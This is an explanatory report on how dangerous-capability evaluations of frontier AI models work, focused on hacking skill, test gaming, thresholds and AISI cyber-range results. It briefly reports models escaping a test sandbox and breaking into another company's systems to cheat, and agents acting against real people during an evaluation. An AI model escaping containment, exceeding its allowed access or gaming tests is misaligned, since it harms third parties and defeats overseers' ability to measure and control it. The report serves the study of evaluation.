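# When a dangerous AI capability is also the product developers sell

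## What risk evaluations are for, and what selling the capability could change

A dangerous-capability evaluation, or risk evaluation, tests whether an AI model has a skill that could help someone cause severe harm. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and code and are then trained further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Before companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release a new model, they check how well it can hack into computer systems, how much it could help a person make a biological or chemical weapon, and how much AI research it can do on its own. The results inform decisions about who may use the model and under what safeguards.

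Developers deliberately train models for hacking and AI research, because businesses pay for models that find security flaws in software and AI companies want models that speed up their own research. By contrast, models have mostly gained the biology and chemistry skills that a weapon-maker would need as a by-product of general improvement. This difference could change what a high test score means, how early models reach it, and how the company responds.

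### Tests as early warning

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) explains what these tests are for. The paper came from researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, and it uses "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It distinguishes what a model can do, which dangerous-capability evaluations test, from what it tends to do. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, AI development, deception, persuasion and the ability to spread outside the developer's control.

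To get early warning of danger, a developer planning a large training run tests weaker models from earlier runs or from experiments leading up to this one, and tries to forecast how dangerous the planned model will be. It tests again at intervals during training and before release. A worrying result should prompt a response, such as investigating the cause, altering the training methods, training a smaller model, or delaying the run. The tests need a wide range of difficulty so that researchers can watch a skill approach the danger point over several models.

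In their 2023 paper, Shevlane and colleagues had in mind dangerous skills, such as cyber offence or weapons design, that a developer could train into a model "without actively seeking these capabilities". They also worried that developers who wanted a model to look harmless might train it against the tests. They compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and proposed keeping some tests private. A company that sells security tools instead wants its model to score high on hacking, or at least on the large part of hacking that defenders also need. The paper comes close to this case when it notes that dangerous-capability results often track a model's overall ability, so sharing them before release could tip off competitors about a coming product.

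### The thresholds

Test results affect a developer's decisions mainly through capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous skill, set in the developer's safety policy, that trigger safeguards or limits on release. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023 and describes the principle as an "if-then" commitment. If a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company must apply a certain level of protection.

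OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories of capability and defines each by both a benefit and a risk. Biological and chemical capabilities can lead to cures but also lower the barriers to weapons. Cybersecurity capabilities can protect vulnerable systems but also enable attacks at scale. AI self-improvement can bring helpful capabilities sooner but also make human control harder. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for tracking a risk, which do not include customer demand for the capability: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

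Each category has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release. A model at Critical could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, quotes the wording for High. In biology and chemistry, the model gives "novices" with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available to them in 2021. In self-improvement, the model's effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers in 2024. In cybersecurity, the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. OpenAI placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High for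 cybersecurity, and in August 2026 it said it could not rule out Critical for a new model.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that a model reaches this threshold when AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The company has also reworded CB-2. According to a third-party log of policy changes, ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older text referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer text requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing a world-leading specialist seems harder than assisting a team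 that already has experts, so a test result that was once near the threshold could now be further below it.

For hacking, developers have moved toward similar definitions. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have all published safety policies, finds two recurring thresholds. The first concerns uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with their other resources. In this case, the task is carrying out sophisticated attacks, and the people have little expertise. The second concerns attacks that a model carries out from start to finish on its own. Nearly every company also watches for zero-day exploits, working attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The Forum concedes that firms have no agreed meaning for "significant" uplift. It also suggests that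 a company could map its threat scenarios to its model's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks. Developers know this benchmark best as a way to show how well a model codes, so the same score could be used both to advertise a model and to assess its danger.

### Skills with buyers and skills without

The closest thing to a published argument about this overlap is *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 paper by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Musheno observes that AI training disproportionately improves skills that are easy to validate, such as coding. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can automatically grade millions of attempts at writing code or exploits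 by testing whether they work. It can't check a laboratory protocol for growing a virus in the same way. Cyber operations also take place entirely on computers, whereas biology needs materials and physical experiments. CSIS uses these points to explain why AI has become dangerous faster in cyber than in biology.

The link between how developers train a skill and how far anyone can trust the test for it is a reconstruction. It combines Musheno's observation with older work on incentives and measurement, most of which has nothing to do with hacking or pathogens. Developers sell coding, security work and research help, and they train for these directly (direct optimization). Ability in weapons-relevant biology has mostly risen as a result of training on other things (an indirect gain). A test score is a sample of a skill, and how well it represents the whole skill depends on how the skill was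 acquired. So the same rise in score may mean something different on a hacking test than on a virology test.

The boundary between the two groups is unclear and changes over time. A model may learn a good deal about hacking from ordinary programming training alone, but OpenAI has also built models specifically for security work. Biology is also moving from one group to the other, now that OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind to life scientists. How the developer trained the model is what matters for a given test, and companies disclose little about that.

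It helps to have a name for what may be changing. "Warning value" is a working term, not an established one, for how much a test result reveals about a rise in real ability to do harm, and whether it does so early enough for someone to act. It breaks into four questions:

- What does the score show about the skill outside the test?
- How fully did the testers bring the skill out?
- How much lead time does the result give before the harm becomes practical?
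- Does anyone act on it?

A risk evaluation can be accurate without delaying a model's release. A company might elicit a model's full hacking ability to serve its customers, publish an accurate score, and release the model the same day.

### A simple model of a rising score

Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor on a risk evaluation. Three kinds of improvement could have contributed. General gain (G) is improvement at everything, from reasoning better or keeping track of more information at once. Domain gain (D) is improvement in the domain being tested, such as learning how real networks fit together. Test-specific gain (T) is improvement at this sort of test that doesn't carry over to anything else, such as knowing the answer format or the stock tricks of puzzle-setters.

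Score change = G + D + T

Change in harmful ability = 0.5G + 0.9D

The weights 0.5 and 0.9 are illustrative, as are all the numbers that follow. The thought behind them is that general improvement helps with a real attack, but only partly, since attacks also demand know-how that cleverness can't replace. Domain skill carries over more fully. T gets no weight, by definition. Three invented cases show how the same rise can come about:

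| Invented case | G | D | T | Rise in score | Rise in harmful ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement only | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Broad training in the domain | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 11.2 |
| Training close to the test | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 5.6 |

Direct training can thus make a rise mean more than it would have, or much less. With these weights, replacing a point of G with a point of D adds 0.4 to harmful ability, and replacing it with a point of T subtracts 0.5. A directly trained rise therefore means more than a purely general one when T is less than four-fifths of D. T is half of D in the second case, so the rise means more, and three times D in the third, so it means less.

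The ordering depends on the weights. Someone who thinks a clever enough model can work out most domain knowledge for itself might raise the weight on G from 0.5 to 0.7. The purely general rise then gives 14, while broad domain training gives 12.8. People who disagree about how much danger follows from raw intelligence will therefore disagree about how to read a hacking score, even if they agree on how the developer trained the model.

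An outsider sees only the 20, but can roughly split it by looking at other tests. The model's gains on tests of unrelated subjects give an idea of G. If it gains much less on a fresh, private test of the same skill, the shortfall is probably T. This is another reason to use private tests, which Shevlane and colleagues wanted in order to catch models that had learned to look safe.

### What happens to a measure when someone aims at it

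In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a worker has several duties and is paid according to the one the employer can measure, the worker shifts effort to that duty from the others. Teachers who get bonuses for exam results, for example, drill students for exams. AI developers similarly spend their training budgets on skills that have customers and can be graded automatically. In the terms of the model, D and T accumulate in those skills, while biology until recently got mostly G.

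The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explain all four, and each has a plausible counterpart in a hacking test.

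In the regressional kind, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for a high measure also selects for cases where the measure overstates the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Similarly, a developer that keeps whichever version of a model scores best on security puzzles will keep some that are merely good at puzzles. In the extremal kind, optimization pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Puzzle scores may have separated weak hackers from middling ones but still be a poor guide to the very best. This kind is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. In the causal kind, the measure and the goal moved together without one causing the other, so raising the measure doesn't advance the goal, as when a model learns the layout of a particular test network.

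The adversarial kind, in which somebody games the measure, now has a literal example. As CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. This made their test scores worthless, but because cheating on a hacking test can require hacking, the break-in was better evidence of hacking ability than any score could have been.

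In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure too far does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the gap between measure and goal, and in particular on how often that gap takes extreme values. The law is more likely to hold when extreme values are frequent. In a risk test, the weak form is a score on T that keeps climbing after D has stalled. The strong form would be a score that climbs while the harmful ability shrinks, so the test would raise a false alarm. That seems unlikely for hacking, where the training aims at something close to the dangerous skill, but nobody has measured it.

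### Training on the test task

The best experimental evidence that T can be large comes from ordinary benchmarks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied training that uses knowledge of what kind of task the test contains, for instance by mixing question-and-answer examples into the training text or choosing data according to how much it lifts benchmark scores. This practice falls short of cheating, which would mean that the test questions themselves had leaked into the training data. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) draws nearly the same distinction, between contamination by individual test items and overtraining on a type of task.

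Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 models of widely varying size and scored them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy and C is the computation used in training. Below the point c, models score at the chance rate r; above it, accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation at the rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention such practices, and 0 for older ones. θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones at equal computation, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

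Next they gave every model the same extra training on the type of task, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for one test and 600,000 mathematics problems for the other. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved a lot while the newer ones had barely improved, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained this way.

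Two checks support the result. When the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models, gaps of about the original size appeared, and giving it to every model closed them. The researchers also rewrote the questions from two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in the multiple-choice style of MMLU. Newer models had no advantage on the original versions but led by 11 or 12 points on the rewritten ones. Their lead on MMLU seems to have come largely from skill at answering multiple-choice questions, which is an almost pure case of T.

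Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an edge and the organizers let everyone train that way. That approach works well for ranking models fairly, but a risk evaluation has a different aim. A runner who has trained at altitude really does run faster in Mexico City. Likewise, a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may really be better at mathematics, even if a rival could catch up with the same training. If a developer trains a model on thousands of realistic break-ins, the fact that older models would have benefited equally doesn't protect the owner of a network. The study shows that T can account for a large gap on a multiple-choice test, but it offers little evidence about how much of a gain in hacking is T and how much is D.

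Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, give models equal preparation without a separate training set. They first train a model by reinforcement learning on a single solved example, which teaches it the format. Then they train it on the test questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions of it that other groups had trained further for reasoning. Those versions had led the original by 27 points on average, but the lead almost disappeared after equal preparation. One exception was models that had learned from the worked solutions of a much stronger model. They kept a consistent advantage, so that training had evidently added something new. The experiments used small models and mathematics problems, and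 the much larger training runs of 2026 may add more.

The breadth of the training target matters too. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers trained over 500 models on text chosen for its resemblance to benchmark questions. When they chose text to match ten standard benchmarks, the models needed less than half the computation of a strong baseline to reach the same score on them, but their broader abilities were weaker. When they chose text to match 39 other, varied benchmarks, the models still equalled or beat the baselines on the original ten, which the researchers had not targeted. By analogy, a developer that trains across the whole range of security work probably gets a good deal of D, and one that trains on a narrow family of puzzles gets more T. Paying customers push developers toward broader training because they notice when a tool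 fails on their own code.

### How fully testers bring the skill out

The reasons given so far suggest that scores for commercial skills may run high, but weak elicitation can push scores down. Elicitation is the effort that goes into bringing out the best a model can do, through better prompts, software tools, a larger computing budget or extra training on the task (fine-tuning). Scores depend heavily on that effort, and a test done with too little of it can miss a skill altogether. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which researchers had used for many months before anyone showed that it did much better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step.

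A developer that sells a skill has a strong incentive to find ways to make the model perform it better. Over months, its engineers build tools around the model and its customers complain when it falls short. If the skill is hacking, risk evaluators can use those tools and that feedback when they test the model. For a skill with no buyers, evaluators have to do this work themselves in the few weeks before release, and their employer has little incentive to help because a high score would only oblige it to add safeguards.

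The experiments on test familiarity suggest that the resulting understatement could be large. In the MMLU and GSM8K study, some older models that had only been guessing made double-digit gains after a little preparation. Wang and Heckel also tried their method on a test of clinical diagnosis, a specialist task their models had not been specifically trained for. The models scored poorly at first, but after preparation that included no new medical data, their accuracy was comparable to that of doctors. A virology test is more like this diagnosis test than like a coding benchmark, so a low score on one may reflect the model's unfamiliarity with the exercise. A malicious user with patience, or with access to fine-tuning, would not face the same limit.

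For an early-warning system, understating a danger is worse than overstating it. A hacking score that is too high may lead a company to add safeguards it didn't need, but a biology score that is too low may lead it to release a model without safeguards it did need. Commercial interest improves the warning in this respect, and the improvement could well outweigh some inflation from T.

The benefit has limits. Engineers elicit what customers want, which in security is mostly finding and repairing flaws, so later stages of an attack, such as moving through a network undetected, may get less attention. Better elicitation can also be mistaken for improvement in the model. Suppose a model has a true skill of 50 points and testers bring out 60 per cent of it, for a score of 30. A year later, when the skill is on sale, better tools bring out 90 per cent from a model that is no more able, for a score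 of 45. The 15-point rise reflects a real increase in what users can do with the model, since they have the tools too, but anyone who treats it as a trend in the models themselves will forecast too much improvement.

### How much time a warning gives

Lead time is the interval between a test's first clear signal and when the harm becomes practical. The early-warning plan depends on weak models showing some hint of what strong ones will do, but Shevlane and colleagues had already noted that some capabilities emerge only at larger scale, with little sign beforehand.

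Direct training may ease that difficulty. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, models without special preparation scored no better than guessing on MMLU until their training had used about 10²² operations, and then improved quickly. After preparation with 64,000 examples, models began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a tenth as many. Scores also tracked computation much more closely, with a straight line on a logarithmic scale explaining 95 per cent of the variation in scores, up from 63 per cent. A skill that developers train for should therefore appear in smaller models and improve more smoothly, which makes it easier to forecast. The researchers mention safety as a purpose for which such forecasts might be preferable. If dangerous biological skills are left to emerge as a by-product, evaluators may get less warning from the scores.

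The scores mark only one end of the interval. The other end is the point at which a certain harm becomes feasible for a certain actor, which CSIS calls a gate. Its term for everything the actor can use to reach the gate is a ladder: money, expertise, equipment, materials and access. AI adds rungs to the ladder, and in cyber it can add nearly all of them because the whole operation runs on computers. Little time may therefore pass between a striking test result and a usable attack. In biology, a model can supply a protocol but not the laboratory, the materials or people with practical experience. A crude, late biology test may therefore leave more time than a precise, early hacking test, though this extra time shrinks for actors who already have a laboratory.

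### Whether anyone acts

A developer can more easily act on a warning about a dangerous capability when few customers want that capability. For example, it can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens and lose few customers other than some biologists. A warning about hacking is harder to act on because hacking ability is part of what the developer sells. A test result that crosses the risk threshold also shows the improvement that the sales team wants, and delaying the release can lose customers to a competitor.

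On paper, the response to an evaluation depends on the threshold the model reaches, with no mention of sales. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology or cyber requires OpenAI to tighten its own security and add safeguards against misuse before external release. A High rating in AI self-improvement, a capability whose first customer is OpenAI itself, triggers security controls. When that commentary was written in 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical rating. If a capability has legitimate buyers, a company can also act on a warning and still sell through trusted access, which means releasing a more capable or less restricted model only to vetted customers, an option long unavailable for dangerous biology.

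*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Most of the policies use phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so one company's release can loosen the standard for the next.

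These scores rate companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Anthropic has also since revised its policy. Still, Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's actions from its documents, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. California's SB-53 adds a little pressure by requiring large developers to publish a framework and allowing fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, but it remains unclear what would count as violating a promise to "consider" a pause.

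## Claude Mythos Preview: hacking skill that came with better coding

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. The company held back a general release and gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers so they could fix their own code first. In Anthropic's technical account of the model, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attributed the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work on long tasks unaided. They added that the same improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

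If so, the hacking skill was an indirect gain from directly optimizing another product, coding. To repair a bug, a programmer reads unfamiliar code, guesses where it goes wrong, runs the program to check, and tries again. An attacker does nearly all of this too, but ends by using the bug instead of removing it. In the simple model of a rising score, this kind of training adds general gain (G) and some domain gain (D), but little test-specific gain (T), because the AI hasn't practised for hacking tests. A high hacking score that comes from better coding should therefore carry over fairly well to real software.

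Outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's account. The word "explicitly" limits what Anthropic is claiming, ordinary programming data include many security bugs and their fixes, and Anthropic hasn't published a list of its training tasks. Another company's model offers some support for the account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as good at cyberattacks and raised the same explanation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes this as a trend the institute sees. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* more cautiously says that if hacking skill is a by-product of gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly. OpenAI also trains some models for security work, so GPT-5.5 is a less clear example than Mythos Preview.

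### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the weakness to do something the owner didn't permit. Many of the weaknesses people find never lead to an exploit.

Carlini and colleagues tested both skills on real open-source software. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the most promising, read the code and ran the program to check suspected bugs. A final copy threw out reports that were correct but trivial. The researchers concentrated on memory errors, partly because a standard tool can automatically confirm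 that they are real.

They looked for flaws nobody had reported, since a model can't have memorized those from its training data.

The model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The batch of a thousand runs that found it cost under $20,000 in total. The model also found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. FFmpeg splits each frame into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". A frame with 65,536 slices produces a real slice with that number, which makes the program write data where it shouldn't. Testers had fed FFmpeg random video files for years without catching this. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn the bug into a working exploit. The model did write a working exploit for FreeBSD, an operating system related to OpenBSD. It gives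 full control of a server to someone without an account.

Mythos Preview improved on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. The researchers gave both models flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash at each on a five-tier scale. Opus 4.6 caused around 250 to 275 crashes on the two mildest tiers, and Mythos Preview caused 595, just over twice as many. On the top tier, which means complete control over what the program does next, Opus 4.6 had no crashes and Mythos Preview had ten.

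When Anthropic announced the model, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on two that appeared within weeks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and checks for 16 steps toward a full exploit. Mythos Preview reached the last step, running arbitrary code, on 21 of the 41. No other model reached it on the standard set-up, though one did so on 2 flaws with its own private tools. On ExploitGym, a larger set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases within two hours and Opus 4.6 in 15. That test ran with several of the targets' usual defences switched off.

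Anthropic staff ran the Claude models in both tests and helped build ExploitGym. ExploitBench's academic developers verified the results and transcripts, so its figures are somewhat more independent than the Firefox ones.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index to find out whether Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a jump or continued the existing trend. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the method, which adapts Epoch's general capabilities index. That index places models on a common scale even when they haven't all taken the same tests. Most of the cyber benchmarks measure exploiting, and only one is purely about defence. The exploiting benchmarks include hacking puzzles, simulated networks, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, and a set of blockchain contracts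 from which the model tries to steal simulated money.

Epoch adjusted some scores for faults in the tests. Many of the software flaws in ExploitGym, for example, probably can't give an attacker control, so Epoch treated 65 per cent as the highest possible score. It found that any ceiling of 50 per cent or more gave much the same result.

Epoch then fitted a straight line to the index since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both intervals are above zero but they overlap slightly, so the evidence that both models beat the trend is stronger than the evidence about the size of the gap between them.

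Two things had hidden that gap. Anthropic had let some testers use an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, then gave its partners a much better version in April. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older tests, and Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes largely from newer, harder ones. Without ExploitBench and ExploitGym, people who relied on public benchmarks could easily have concluded that little had changed.

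### Whether the model finds more flaws

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because no benchmark was both hard enough and limited to that skill. Epoch instead counted the serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded for 21 organizations. In April the count was 142 per cent above its 2025 average, and in May it was 262 per cent above that average.

The rise coincided with a surge in spending. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for companies and developers, supplied up to $100 million in credits for the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the participants included Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with more than 40 other organizations. They might have found many of the same flaws if they had spent as much on running Opus 4.6 over their code, but nobody has published that comparison. Vulnerabilities are also recorded some time after they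 are discovered, so some of the April figure may reflect earlier work.

Partners' reports are favourable but not conclusive. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said the model was as good as elite security researchers but had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models of this class, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. These companies had free access and reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

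Two other cases suggest that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had shown off. Recognizing a published flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models match Mythos Preview. In curl, a data-transfer tool that other AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four others that weren't real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding issues than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

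Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, and that its advantage in finding them may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The two skills are connected, because a model that can write an exploit can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues had professional contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Better sorting helps defenders a lot, because they have more reports than they can handle. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found.

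The spending on Glasswing presents risk evaluators with the elicitation problem on a larger scale. Searching with that budget reveals far more of a model's skill than any pre-release testing budget would allow, but evaluators then can't tell how much of the rise in performance came from the model itself rather than the spending.

### The 32-step attack

Benchmarks that test single flaws leave out most of what an intruder does after getting in. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network during the test.

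AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the April results. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that limit.

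A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. A safety policy that requires tests only when a new model comes out could miss a gain like the one between these two versions of Mythos Preview.

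The average number of steps contained more warning than the number of completed attacks. Suppose, as a simplification, that every step has the same chance *p* of success and that the first failure ends the attempt. Then:

Average steps completed = p + p² + … + p³²

Chance of finishing = p³²

An average of 16 steps implies that *p* is about 0.953 and the chance of finishing is 22 per cent. An average of 22 steps implies a *p* of about 0.976 and a 46 per cent chance. The actual results were a little worse, at zero and three finishes out of ten respectively, perhaps because the later steps are harder. A model with a 22 per cent chance would fail ten times in a row about 9 per cent of the time, so the zero for Opus 4.6 was weak evidence that it couldn't finish. Halving the failure rate per step, from 4.7 to 2.4 per cent, roughly doubles the chance of completing the whole attack, so a modest improvement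 in reliability can look like a sudden new skill.

The halfway result gave about two months of lead time. Opus 4.6, which got halfway, came out in February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could finish, on 7 April. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, four months after Opus 4.6. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and passes risky requests to a weaker model. Cheng and colleagues allowed 6 to 12 months from late May for models of this level to become widely available, or roughly 9 to 15 months from Opus 4.6. That interval matters most for a company with poor security, because by the end of it attackers can expect to have the skill without anyone's permission.

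These intervals start on the day Opus 4.6 came out, but people are warned only once somebody runs the test and shares the result, so the usable time was shorter. As late as March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but a month later it was a poor guide to what Anthropic's best model could do.

### Networks with defences

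AISI concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access. Finishing The Last Ones doesn't show that a model can break into a well-run company. AISI also warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to separate the best models, and began building harder ranges.

The next, "Doing Life", added antivirus software on every machine and removed some outdated protocols. By late July no model had completed all 23 steps, but Mythos Preview had reached step 21 and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 had reached step 22. As before, the partial results gave some warning that a model might soon finish.

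On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates a research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to obtain the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research department's systems. Both succeeded in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI saw both models form hypotheses about the protected services, design experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier ranges.

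AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute said, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A test can give early warning only if it is ready while models still fail it in informative ways, and at this pace five months is a serious delay.

The result still has large gaps. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human or AI team responded to alarms, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the outer defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the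 result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. AISI calls the findings a floor, since bigger budgets or better tools could improve them. Because OpenAI also trains models for security directly, nobody can credit this result to better coding alone.

Testing has become riskier. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that in August the institute reported an evaluation in which AI agents had gone outside their task and acted against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October. Meanwhile, governments had less outside information about the models that worried them most.

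### Doubling times

AISI also tracks progress by measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would take. AISI uses a separate set of self-contained hacking tasks, a reliability of 80 per cent and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions.

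In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raised the implied growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend. AISI says it can't yet tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

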